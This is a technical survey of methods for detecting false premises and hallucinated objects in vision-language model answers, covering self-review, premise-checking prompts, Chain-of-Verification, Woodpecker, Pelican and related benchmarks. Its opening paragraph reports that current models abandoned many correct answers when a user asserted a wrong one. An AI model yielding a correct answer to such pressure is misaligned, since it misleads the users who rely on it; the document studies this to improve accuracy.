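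All these models are old, and no comparable test of neutral review on current models shows how much has changed. Islam and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can still abandon right answers under pressure. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer in a second message. Grok-4.2-Reasoning gave up the smallest share of its right answers (10.8%) and Mistral-Small-4 the largest (54.5%), averaged over five phrasings of the challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up 51.2%. Asking "Are you sure?" would probably lead models to abandon fewer right answers, because it doesn't suggest a particular wrong one. The test also couldn't measure how often models correct their mistakes when challenged, because it included only questions they had first answered correctly.

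When most questions are sound, a review that spoils even a small share of the replies to them can do more harm than good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and the model misses 30 of them. A review that repairs half of those misses fixes 15 errors. If it also turns 2% of the replies to the 950 sound questions into false alarms, it adds 19 errors, four more than it fixed.

### Why the first answer gets in the way

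When a model reviews its own answer, that answer is in its context and may influence the second look much as the question influenced the first. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on pairs of images in which a small edit changes the right answer to a question. Some models repeated their earlier answer more often when the edited image followed it in the same conversation. A review might therefore work better as a new request that leaves out the first answer, though *VisualFLIP* does not test this.

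Research on text-only models supports this. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the errors came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often led to a correction, so the models had the ability but needed a prompt to use it. But when *Sherlock* (2025) planted a mistake in the reasoning of vision-language models, replies that went on to use words such as "wait" and "however" did not necessarily end in the right answer.

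A correction also doesn't always come from looking at the image again. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes reasoning that rejected a claim about a kite because kites usually fly high. That reasoning would fail on a photo of a kite lying on the grass. Current models also don't always recognise faulty reasoning by others. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,997 pieces of reasoning about images. The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the type of error in 66.65% of cases.

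### Trained reviewers

Poor results from prompting do not show that review is useless, because a developer can also train a model to do it. The best-known example is Volcano, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Volcano*, built from LLaVA-1.5. After giving a first answer, it goes through a loop:

1. Critique: the model writes feedback on its current answer, using the image and the question.
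2. Revise: it writes a new answer based on the feedback.
3. Decide: it compares the two answers, in random order, and picks the better one.

If Volcano picks its old answer over the revised one, the loop stops. Otherwise the revised answer replaces the old one and the loop repeats, up to three times. To produce training examples, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a text description of each image, a model's answer and the correct answer, and had it write feedback on the model's answer. The correct answer served as the revision in each example.

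On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 invented content in 55% of its answers, and the Volcano model built from it did so in 49%. The rate for Volcano's first answers, before any review, was 52%, so about half the gain came from the training rather than the review. When the researchers kept the revised answer without the third step, which can reject a bad revision, the rate rose to 56%, worse than with no review. A difference of four points is only about four answers here, but the pattern matches the tests of prompted review, which also had no separate step for rejecting a bad revision.

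There is less evidence on false premises. Volcano raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.2% on POPE, a benchmark of direct questions about whether an object is in the image, but the published tests do not measure embedded claims separately. The loop is also slow, because each reply takes four to ten rounds of writing, compared with one for an ordinary model.

More recent work has moved towards training models to correct themselves within a single reply, and it confirms that prompting is a weak substitute. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found that models rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one during ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Even when models were prompted to correct themselves during training, the share of such corrections was below 1%, so the researchers built extra training examples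 by pairing wrong answers with right ones.

A developer who cannot train a model can still use Volcano's third step. The program keeps the first reply, obtains a revision and asks the model in a new request which of the two fits the image better, without saying which came first. This takes two more requests and, like any comparison by the same model, can repeat a misreading of the image. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, it will choose the reply that says "cat".

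## Listing the question's premises and checking each one

In premise checking, a program lists the question's premises and has the model check each one against the image in a separate request that leaves out the question. Only then does the program ask the model for an answer. With longer reasoning and self-review, the user's question stays in the model's context while the model examines the image.

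### The steps and their prompts

The prompts here are untested examples. Square brackets mark the text that the program fills in.

1. Extract the premises. A language model receives the question without the image. If it had the image, it might quietly write "dog" where the user wrote "cat".

> Here is a question about an image: [question]. List everything it takes for granted about the image: which things are there, what they are like, how many there are and where they are. Leave out what the question asks to find out. Do not answer it.

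2. Split them into single claims.

> Rewrite this list so that each line states one fact. Repeat each thing's name instead of writing "it", and keep names such as "bath towel" whole. Add nothing and leave nothing out. List things first, then their properties, then the relations between them. Note which earlier lines each line depends on.

3. Turn each claim into a neutral question.

> Turn each line into a question that does not reveal the claimed answer. For a property, ask "What colour is the cushion?" rather than "Is the cushion red?" For a relation, name only one of the two things and ask what, if anything, is in that position.

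4. Ask each question in a new request, with the image but without the user's question.

> Answer from the image in one short sentence: [neutral question]. Include everything that fits. If nothing does, say "none". If you cannot tell, say "unclear".

5. Compare each answer with its claim, then combine the verdicts. The comparison needs no image.

> Someone claimed that [claim]. An observer of the image was asked "[neutral question]" and answered "[answer]". Reply "supported" if the answer shows that the claim is true, "contradicted" if the claim and the answer cannot both be true, and "unclear" otherwise.

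6. Answer or correct, with the image and the user's question.

> Answer the user's question, using the image and these findings: [claims, answers and verdicts]. If a claim is contradicted, say so first. If the findings show which real thing the user meant, answer about that thing and call it by its correct name. Mention an unclear claim only if the answer depends on it. If every claim is supported, just answer.

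The rules in the second prompt resemble those in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), where a language model splits written reasoning into single facts, replaces pronouns with names and records which steps depend on which.

For the question "What breed is the cat on the sofa beside the red cushion?", the first three steps might produce six claims and six questions.

| Claim | Neutral question | Answer from the photo | Verdict |
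|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | Which animals, if any, are in the image? | A dog | Contradicted |
| There is a sofa | What furniture, if any, is in the image? | A sofa | Supported |
| There is a cushion | What, if anything, is on the sofa? | A dog and a cushion | Supported |
| The cushion is red | What colour is the cushion? | Red | Supported |
| The cat is on the sofa | Which animal, if any, is on the sofa? | A dog | Contradicted |
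| The cat is beside the cushion | What, if anything, is beside the cushion? | A dog | Contradicted |

The last two claims fail only because the first one does. Since the list records that they depend on it, the program can report one mistake instead of three. The answers for those two claims are still useful because they show that the user's description fits the dog. The final reply can be "There is no cat in this photo. The animal on the sofa is a dog, probably a chocolate Labrador."

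The order of the questions matters in the fourth step. The program should ask "What colour is the cushion?" only after the model has reported a cushion, because the question itself assumes that there is one.

### Extracting premises from the question

*The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) is a precedent for the first two steps. It divides premises into three orders: a thing is present, a thing has an attribute, or two things are related. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" implies that there is a man, that there is a racket, and that the man is holding it. The researchers used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to convert each question into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, then read the premises off the graph.

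They left out questions about existence and number because the wording alone does not show what such questions presuppose. "Is the little girl moving?" presupposes that there is a little girl, but not that she is moving. The first prompt above handles this by excluding whatever the question is meant to find out.

Mahendru and colleagues then built QRPE, a dataset of 53,911 cases. Each case has a question, an image that fits it, and a similar image in which exactly one of the question's premises is false. For a question about the colour of a fork, the second image showed a meal with chopsticks. Ray and colleagues' older dataset, which paired questions and images at random, matched the same question with an image of a man playing baseball. In a manual check of 1,000 QRPE cases, 97.3% of the supposedly false premises were false.

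Small networks trained to spot questions that don't match an image did consistently better when they received the premises as an extra input. This supports making premises explicit, though the networks were trained for the task rather than prompted. About 93% of the premises in the QRPE dataset concern only whether something is present. None concerns a relation, because the researchers could not find enough suitable images.

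### Why the checks should not contain the question

The case for separate requests comes from text-only models. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft's facts, answer those questions, and revise. Like the user's question here, the draft may contain false claims that the model tends to repeat.

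"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" compared four ways of having a model check its own draft. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the test questions in one request, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answered them in a second request that contained only the questions. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate request. The last version added a further request in which the model compared each answer with the draft.

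The table gives the results for Llama 65B, now an old model. The first column shows the share of correct items in lists of people by profession and birthplace, and the second shows the same for harder lists based on Wikipedia categories. The third is a factual accuracy score for short biographies.

| Version | People | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
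| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. Putting each question in its own request made little further difference on the two list tasks, where the two-step version was slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. A developer who wants fewer requests could therefore try asking all the neutral questions together, as long as the prompt leaves out the user's question. The explicit comparison produced the largest gain on the biographies, so the procedure above makes it a separate step.

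Only about 17% of the people the model listed in its draft were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual test questions correctly. These figures measure somewhat different things, since naming people born in a city is harder than saying where one person was born. Similarly, for images, "Is there a cat?" is easier to answer than "What breed is the cat?"

Checking also removed correct answers. On the lists of people, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction, but it is more than a third. In premise checking, the equivalent error would be a false alarm, where the model rejects a true premise.

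### Yes/no questions and open questions

In the factored version, precision on the Wikipedia lists was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. The difference is small for 55 test questions, but there is a plausible reason for it. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw examples in which ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

Vision-language models have shown the same tendency. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, link it to training data with few examples where the correct answer is no. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given an all-black image and a statement to judge often invented visual evidence for the statement, in one case a person washing dishes at a sink.

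On direct questions in PVFH-Bench, the models wrongly denied fewer than 3% of present objects but wrongly confirmed 22% of confusable absent ones, so a "no" is much stronger evidence than a "yes".

Open questions have the opposite weakness. If the prompt is "What is on the sofa?", the model's answer may include the dog but leave out the cushion. Combining the two forms could offset both weaknesses. The program sends the open question first. If the answer conflicts with the user's claim or doesn't mention the object, the program sends "Is there a cushion in the image?" in a separate request and objects to the claim only if the answer is no.

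### The checker and the "unclear" verdict

Only the fourth and sixth steps need a model that accepts images. Any competent language model can do the others, and a developer can use a small one if it splits claims reliably.

Using the same model to examine the image and answer the question is convenient, but as with self-review, the model can repeat its own misreading. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly warns that, for text, Chain-of-Verification may approve wrong answers when the model has only its own knowledge to rely on. Using a different model as the checker helps only if it reads images more accurately, or at least makes its mistakes on different images.

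An "unclear" verdict can mean that the object is too small or dark to make out, or that no image could settle the claim. *MMOOC* has an example of the second kind, a question that begins by asking whether a place is the capital of France and adds "given that it was built in 1800". Treating an "unclear" verdict as a contradiction would raise false alarms on many sound questions, while treating it as support would hide the uncertainty. If the cushion is too dark for the model to tell its colour, a reply about the dog's breed need not mention it, but a reply about whether the red cushion matches the curtains should say that the colour is unclear.

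### LogicCheckGPT: asking in both directions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Closed Loop*, developed a prompting method for images that tests whether an object exists. Their method, LogicCheckGPT, works as follows:

1. The vision-language model describes the object in question.
2. A language model extracts attributes from the description and replaces the object's name with "the object".
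3. For each attribute, the program asks the vision-language model for all the objects in the image that have it.
4. The language model checks whether each reply mentions the original object.

If the program asks n questions in the third step and m of the replies mention the object, the object's score is m ÷ n. A score below a threshold, set between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the model, means the object is probably absent.

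Suppose the program checks for a cat that isn't in the image. If asked to describe the cat, the model might say it is curled up on the sofa. If then asked to name all the objects curled up on the sofa, the model might name only a dog. Only the first question assumes there is a cat. The second asks for "all" the objects because questions that began "What is" tended to bring up only the most obvious one. Performance improved as the number of attributes rose to about five, but little beyond that.

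Wu and colleagues tested the method on POPE's direct questions, using 50 images and 300 questions in each setting, half of them about present objects. In the hardest setting, the absent objects are things that often appear alongside those in the image. The published scores are accuracy, A, and F1, which combines two measures of how well the "yes" answers match the truth. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the share of present objects that the model confirms is

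t = F1 × (1 − A) ÷ (1 − F1).

The share of present objects it denies is then 1 − t, and the share of absent objects it denies is 2A − t. The last two columns use these formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects denied | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% → 82.0% | 2% → 81% | 1% → 17% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.7% → 82.7% | 59% → 93% | 14% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% → 90.0% | 73% → 94% | 7% → 14% |
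| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.7% → 89.0% | 87% → 97% | 13% → 19% |

Accuracy rose for all four models, but they also denied a larger share of the objects that were present. On a balanced test, the gain outweighs the loss. If only 5% of 1,000 such questions concerned absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 would correctly deny about 10 more absent objects and wrongly deny about 70 more present ones. A lower threshold would reduce the wrong denials, and Wu and colleagues report that high thresholds reject many present objects.

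The method can work well with a less capable language model. When the smaller Vicuna-13B replaced GPT-3.5 for the text steps, LLaVA-1.5 still reached 87.3% in the hardest setting.

### Pelican: splitting a claim and keeping track of its parts

*Pelican* (Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran, 2024) checks a claim formed from a question and a model's answer. A language model splits the claim into predicates, such as "exists" or "position", and writes a question for each one. It then writes code that answers the questions with an object detector and a vision-language model, and judges the claim as a whole.

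Two features of Pelican matter for premise checking. It uses shared variables to record which object a claim is about, so that later questions concern the same person or cushion, and it passes earlier answers on to later questions. Sahu and colleagues removed these features in turn and tested Pelican on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions that scores each category out of 200. Without shared variables, the position score fell from 122 to 98. When they also stopped passing answers on, the colour score fell from 160 to 70. They give the example of a question about a car's colour, where the code may not account for there being several cars unless it has the earlier answer.

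This is consistent with Chain-of-Verification, in which isolating the checks helped. Pelican passes on answers obtained from the image, whereas the joint version of Chain-of-Verification exposes the checks to an unverified draft. A premise checker can therefore give the model the information that there are two cushions, one on the left and one on the right, as long as it does not include the user's belief that there is a cat.

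Pelican's overall results were mixed for LLaVA-1.6, the strongest model tested. On MME, the model's scores rose from 138 to 178 for position and from 155 to 172 for counting, but fell by 10 each for existence and colour. On MMHal-Bench, the share of its answers containing invented content fell from 41% to 38%, a difference of about three answers out of 96.

### What recent work has tested

POPE and MME test claims with direct questions, so their results don't show how well the whole procedure catches a claim embedded in another question. More recent work on embedded claims has mostly measured the problem or trained models to avoid it. Wang and colleagues leave premise verification to future research. Li and colleagues, who built the JBA set, report significant improvements from a training framework, but a developer who can only change the prompts can't use it.

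*Grounding the Score* (2026) uses a related idea to score step-by-step reasoning about images. It lists the visual premises of each step as a checklist and compares them with structured evidence extracted once from the image. A premise checker could also save requests by extracting evidence only once, but a single extraction may omit details, as image descriptions do.

### How false alarms add up

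Suppose a question has k true premises, and each passes its check with probability s. If the checks err independently, all of them pass with probability sᵏ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − sᵏ.

In PVFH-Bench, models confirmed present objects 97.36% of the time. If each check is independent and has that accuracy, a question with three true premises has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.9736³) of having at least one wrongly rejected. For a question with six true premises, such as one about the dog on the sofa beside the red cushion, the chance is 14.8%.

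| Chance that a true premise passes | 1 check | 3 checks | 6 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 40.1% |
| 97.36% | 2.6% | 7.7% | 14.8% | 23.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% over six checks, each check may wrongly fail only about once in 600 times.

The 97.36% figure may be slightly too low. In the benchmark's manual audit, only 41 of 43 labels for present objects were valid, so some apparent errors may be correct denials. Errors are rarely independent, because a dark or cluttered photo can make several checks fail together. Depending on how much the errors overlap, three checks at this rate could produce false alarms on 2.6% to 7.9% of questions.

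The possible gain is larger, because accuracy was 77.78% on direct questions about confusable absent objects but 43.51% on embedded ones. If separate checks were as accurate as the answers to direct questions, they would catch about 34 more of every 100 such false premises. This comparison does not test separate checks, though, because the direct questions already named the right object, whereas a real system would first have to extract it from the user's wording.

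The balance also depends on the model. The next table applies the PVFH-Bench scores to 1,000 questions, of which 50 assume a confusable absent object and 950 have three true premises each. The calculation treats errors as independent and counts only false alarms from the checks.

| Model | Direct | Embedded | Extra catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with reasoning | 78.3% | 36.8% | 21 | 0 |
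| Qwen3.5-Plus, without reasoning | 79.8% | 74.8% | 3 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8% | 1.9% | 30 | 96 |

The checks look most promising for Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning, which confirmed all 258 present objects. Its true error rate may not be zero, however, since a model that wrongly denied 1% of present objects could also confirm all 258. Without reasoning, the same model already handled embedded claims nearly as well as direct ones, so checking would mostly add false alarms.

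Confirming each objection with a second question reduces false alarms much more than catches. If the program checks six claims at the average rates and objects only when two independent checks of the same claim both fail, the false-alarm rate drops from 14.8% to 0.4%, and the catch rate drops from 77.8% to 60.5%. In the same 1,000 questions, with six true premises in each of the 950 sound ones, that means about 30 catches instead of 39, and 4 false alarms instead of 141. Two checks of the same photo by the same model will not be independent, so both rates will probably fall by less than this.

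### Where the checks go wrong

The extraction step can miss a premise. For example, "Why has the cat stopped eating?" presupposes that the cat was eating earlier, which is not an object, attribute or relation in the photo. The step can also list something the user only asked about. If the user asks whether the dog is asleep and the list includes "the dog is asleep", the program may object to a claim the user never made.

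Splitting can also distort a claim. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023), a study of text, gives examples of a language model leaving phrases such as "this album" unexplained, repeating the whole claim instead of dividing it, or joining two facts with "and" when the claim denied that both were true. Sahu and colleagues' language model shortened "bath towel" to "towel", and the object detectors then failed to find it.

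Relations between objects are especially easy to lose when a question is split into separate claims. Suppose a photo shows a dog beside a blue cushion, with a red cushion on a chair across the room. A user who mentions "the dog beside the red cushion" is wrong, even though "there is a red cushion" and "the dog is beside a cushion" are both true. The list has to show that both claims are about the same cushion, and Pelican uses shared variables to do this.

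A question can suggest an object without naming it. LogicCheckGPT failed to detect trees that the model had invented when describing one photo. This happened because the model had given the trees branches and lush green leaves, and it answered "trees" when asked which objects had branches. A question about which animal has whiskers and pointed ears would likewise suggest a cat.

Checks on number and position are less reliable than checks on existence. On MME, LLaVA-1.5 without Pelican scored 175 for existence, 88 for counting and 103 for position. If three of the six checks concern existence and pass true claims 97.36% of the time, and the other three pass them 90% of the time, the false-alarm rate is about 33%.

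When a premise involves a number, the program can at least do the comparison itself. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), the claim that there are at least seven wine bottles becomes the question "How many wine bottles are in the image?", and code tests whether the answer is seven or more. This avoids suggesting a number to the model, but if the model counts six bottles when there are seven, the program will still wrongly flag the claim as false.

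A developer can reduce all these errors by checking only the premises that the answer depends on. For the breed question, checking just the animal would lower the false-alarm rate from 14.8% to 2.6% at the average rates above, but it would leave a mistake about the cushion uncorrected.

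## Correcting a finished answer with outside tools

Like self-review, post-hoc correction starts from a finished answer, but its evidence comes from an outside tool such as an object detector. The tool encodes the image differently from the vision-language model, so it may correctly identify a dog that the model labelled a cat, provided that the program queries it about the right object.

### The five stages of Woodpecker

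The best-known corrector, Woodpecker, is now dated. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built it from existing models without retraining any of them. It has five stages:

1. Extract the main objects. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, receives the answer without the image and lists the objects it mentions. From "The man is wearing a black hat", it would list "man" and "hat".
2. Write questions. A template asks whether each object is in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5-turbo writes further questions about attributes, such as the colour of the hat.
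3. Answer the questions from the image. Grounding DINO settles existence and number. It is an open-vocabulary detector, which takes any name, such as "hat", and returns a box around each match with a score. BLIP-2, an older vision-language model that gives short answers, handles the attributes.
4. Turn the results into a list of visual claims, such as "There is no hat" or "The hat is black". A small language model merges each attribute question with its answer.
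5. Rewrite the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo receives the claims and the original answer, changes as little as possible, and adds the coordinates of each object's box.

In one example, a model wrote that an elephant was walking near a blue bag and a tyre. The detector found two tyres, and the rewritten answer mentioned both.

The procedure works on the output of any model, including commercial ones, because it needs only the text and the image. A developer can also inspect each stage's result to see where a correction came from.

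### Results on POPE

Yin and colleagues used 50 images from POPE and asked six direct questions about each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. They repeated the test in three settings, choosing the absent objects at random, from objects common in photos generally, or, in the adversarial setting, from objects that often appear alongside those in the photo.

The table shows results in the random setting for four models from 2023, before and after correction. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

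| Model | Absent objects denied, of 150 | Present objects confirmed, of 150 | Right answers, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 132 → 145 | 126 → 118 | 258 → 263 |
| Otter | 80 → 142 | 137 → 118 | 217 → 260 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 44 → 142 | 142 → 117 | 186 → 259 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 112 → 140 | 52 → 116 | 164 → 256 |

Before correction, mPLUG-Owl answered 186 of 300 questions correctly (62%). It confirmed 142 of the 150 present objects (94.67%), so the other 44 correct answers were denials of absent objects. Correction added 98 correct denials but removed 25 correct confirmations.

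If only 5% of 1,000 such questions concerned absent objects, however, mPLUG-Owl would make about 33 more correct denials and 158 more incorrect ones at the same rates. LLaVA, the strongest of the four, would make about 4 more correct denials and 51 more incorrect ones.

Correction also narrowed the gap between the four models. In the random setting, they gave between 164 and 258 correct answers before correction and between 256 and 263 after it. In the adversarial setting, the range went from 165–220 to 242–249. Before correction, MiniGPT-4 denied most objects, present or not, and mPLUG-Owl confirmed most of them, but their corrected scores were nearly the same. This suggests that the final answers came mainly from the detector.

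### Counts, colours and descriptions

Yin and colleagues also used four categories of MME. Each category has 30 images, with two questions per image, one with the correct answer yes and the other no. A category's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly.

The largest gains were in counting and colour. LLaVA's counting score rose from 95 to 160 and its colour score from 78 to 155, but its position score rose only from 53 to 55. Yin and colleagues give two possible reasons for the small gain in position: BLIP-2 was weak at judging position, and the language model may not have worked out positions from the box coordinates.

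A third test, LLaVA-QA90, used ten requests to describe an image. GPT-4V received the image with the original and corrected descriptions and scored each out of 10 for accuracy and detail. Accuracy rose for all four models, by between 0.3 points (mPLUG-Owl) and 1.5 points (Otter). Detail rose for three of them, though partly because Woodpecker adds box coordinates. In a published example, GPT-4V's output cited the coordinates as the reason for a higher score. The coordinates also showed GPT-4V which description had been corrected.

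To find out what each tool contributed, Yin and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a dummy that answered "yes" to every MME question. Woodpecker improved the dummy's existence and counting scores when it used only the detector, and the colour score when it used only BLIP-2. The complete system raised the dummy's accuracy from 50% to 79.2%. The dummy did not use the image, so the improvement came entirely from the tools.

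### The detector sets the ceiling

A recent reconstruction of Woodpecker supports the same conclusion. In *RelCheck*, Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini for the language steps and the attribute questions but kept Grounding DINO. They tested this version on LLaVA v1 13B, an old model, with 500 POPE questions in each setting.

Before correction, the model confirmed 98.2% of present objects, largely because it said yes to almost everything. In the adversarial setting, it denied only about 26% of absent objects. Correction raised that figure to about 82% but lowered the share of present objects confirmed to 79.2%. The corrected models in the original experiments confirmed between 76% and 81%, so the rate of wrong denials was about the same as in 2023, despite much better language models.

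Patil and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.4-mini, the model that rewrites the answers, with the larger GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting. A stronger rewriting model still cannot add an object that the detector missed. The MME total was 580 with GPT-5.4 and 585 with GPT-5.4-mini, a difference well within chance.

The more objects a question mentions, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one, just as errors accumulate across premise checks. If each of three present objects had an independent 79.2% chance of being detected, a program that objected to any miss would raise a false alarm on about half of sound questions. However, a sofa that fills the photo is easier to detect than many of the objects in POPE.

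The detector's errors also matter more as the vision-language model improves. Suppose the model answers a share e of yes/no questions wrongly, and the corrector repairs a share w of the wrong answers and spoils a share r of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

ew − (1 − e)r,

so correction helps only if r is below ew ÷ (1 − e). If the corrector repairs 80% of wrong answers, it can spoil up to 49% of the right ones and still help a model that is wrong 38% of the time, as mPLUG-Owl was. For a model that is wrong 14% of the time, the limit is 13%, and for one that is wrong 3% of the time, it is 2.5%.

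### When the answer does not name the object

POPE's question "Is there a cat?" names the object the corrector should check. Woodpecker has a harder time with a false claim embedded in the question, because it takes the objects to check from the answer. Suppose the user asks about the photo of the dog, "What colour is the cat?" If the model replies "Brown", the answer names no object. Woodpecker's first prompt tells the language model to return "None" in such a case, so the detector has nothing to look for and the user gets the reply unchanged.

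A full sentence such as "The cat is brown" would lead the detector to look for a cat. A hedged sentence such as "It may be a brown cat" might go unchecked, because the prompts tell the language model to skip anything the answer presents as uncertain.

Yin and colleagues had a similar problem on POPE and MME, where some models answered only "Yes" or "No". They merged each question and answer into a statement, such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image", and also gave the question to the language model that rewrites the answer.

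Merging the question and answer first is the change that matters for a claim embedded in the question, because the program then checks that claim too. If the question reaches only the final stage, the language model receives the user's mention of a cat, for example, but no evidence about one. The table traces an untested version of this method for the question "What colour is the cat on the sofa beside the red cushion?" and the answer "Brown", assuming that the tools make no mistakes.

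| Use of the question | Objects checked | Visual claims | Likely final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | "Brown." |
| Given only to the rewriting stage | None | None | "The cat is brown." |
| Merged with the answer before the first stage | Cat, sofa, cushion | There is no cat. There is one sofa. There is one red cushion. | "There is no cat on the sofa beside the red cushion." |
| Merged, with an added question about which animals are in the image | Cat, sofa, cushion, any animals | As above, and the only animal is a brown dog. | "There is no cat. The animal on the sofa is a brown dog." |

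The third version detects the false premise but cannot identify the animal, because the program used the detector to check only for things the user mentioned. The fourth adds one neutral question to find out what the animal is.

Attribute questions can add false claims to the list even when the detector is right. If the program asks BLIP-2 "What colour is the cat?" when the image shows only a dog, BLIP-2 may give the dog's colour and answer "Brown". The list would then contain both "There is no cat" and "The cat is brown", and the second claim would support the original answer. As in premise checking, the program should ask about an object's attributes only after confirming that the object is there. RelCheck avoids the contradiction by producing no attribute evidence for objects that the detector doesn't find.

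### How a detector can confirm an absent object

A detector can also report a cat that is not in the image. Ren, Qian Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain why a single detection is weak evidence. An open-vocabulary detector scores how well a region matches a phrase. Rewording the phrase can change the score for the same object, and a background texture, an outline or a neighbouring object can score highly. The scores are mainly for ranking candidate regions, so a score of 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance that the object is there.

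Lowering the detector's threshold for accepting a match helps it find more small or partly hidden cushions, but also makes it accept more regions that only resemble a cat. If the detector mistakes the curled-up dog for a cat, Woodpecker adds a box around the dog as evidence for the claim that there is a cat. A sighted user might notice the mistake from the box, but a blind user would only find the answer better supported.

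Ren and colleagues try to filter out such matches by asking for each object in four ways, for example "cat", "a photo of cat" and "cat in the scene". Their method, SSAV, scores how strongly the image matches the four phrases overall, and whether the best boxes for the different phrases cover the same region and clearly beat the alternatives. It combines the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that either low score pulls the result down. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.42, rather than the ordinary average of 0.55.

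For direct questions, SSAV takes the object from the question, since a one-word answer doesn't name it. It then adjusts the model's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it needs access to those probabilities. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, average POPE accuracy rose by 1.81 points with common absent objects and by 3.17 points in the adversarial setting. On 500 photos, the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%.

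Agreement between phrases should help most against accidental matches, such as a patch of carpet that resembles a cat under only one wording. It offers less protection when the absent object is easily confused with something in the image. If the detector mistakes the dog for a cat, all four phrases may lead to the same box around the dog, and SSAV would count the agreement as support.

A more direct check would be to run the detector with rival names, such as "cat" and "dog", and compare their scores for the same region. The object pairs that Wang and colleagues chose for PVFH-Bench, such as the newspaper and the magazine, would suit a test of this. Some pairs might be as ambiguous for a detector as they were for the models, and a score just above the threshold would not show that uncertainty.

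### A trained reviser

LURE, from the same period as Woodpecker, corrects the answer with a model trained to rewrite it rather than with a detector. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, after studying which objects models tend to invent in descriptions. An object was more likely to be invented if it usually appears with other objects in the description, if the model had given it a low probability, or if it came near the end of the text.

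The reviser is a vision-language model trained to restore a correct description from the image and an altered version of the text. To make the training examples, GPT-3.5 added plausible but absent objects to correct descriptions, and a program replaced uncertain objects and objects near the end of the description with the placeholder "[IDK]". To correct a new description, the program inserts the same placeholders, and the reviser fills in or removes each one.

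LURE suits long descriptions better than replies to a mistaken user. Zhou and colleagues built it for descriptions, where the invented object comes from the model rather than the user. Suppose a user asks about a cat that isn't in the image, and the model replies, "A brown cat is curled up on a sofa beside a red cushion." The user's wording probably makes the model more certain of "cat", so LURE might not replace that word with a placeholder. It could replace "cushion" because that word comes last, even though the cushion is in the image. A one-word reply such as "Brown" has no object to replace.

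### Adding evidence about position

Relations are a weak point of Woodpecker, as its small gain in position on MME showed. Patil and colleagues designed RelCheck to supply the missing evidence. It adds two kinds of claim to Woodpecker's list:

- A trained model called RelTR looks for relations between objects and reports them in a form such as "cat, wearing, hat".
- A short calculation compares the detector's boxes. If the centre of one box lies far enough to the left of another, the program adds the claim that the first object is to the left of the second.

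For one test image, LLaVA's answer placed a car to the left of a fire hydrant. The bounding boxes showed that the car was to the right, and RelCheck corrected the answer. Patil and colleagues' rebuilt version of Woodpecker left the answer unchanged.

On MME's position questions, LLaVA scored 50 without correction, 103 with the rebuilt Woodpecker and 135 with RelCheck. The test has only 60 position questions, all of them about left and right. The calculation cannot judge whether one thing is in front of another, because the boxes contain no depth information. RelCheck did not improve on Woodpecker at counting, because the new claims contain no information about number.

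Checking left and right is still useful, because the models tested in FPCO-Dialog corrected false locations least often. If a user mentioned "the bicycle on the right" and the only bicycle was on the left, comparing the bicycle's bounding box with the middle of the photo would reveal the error without another model. RelCheck compares objects only with each other, so a developer would have to add this check.

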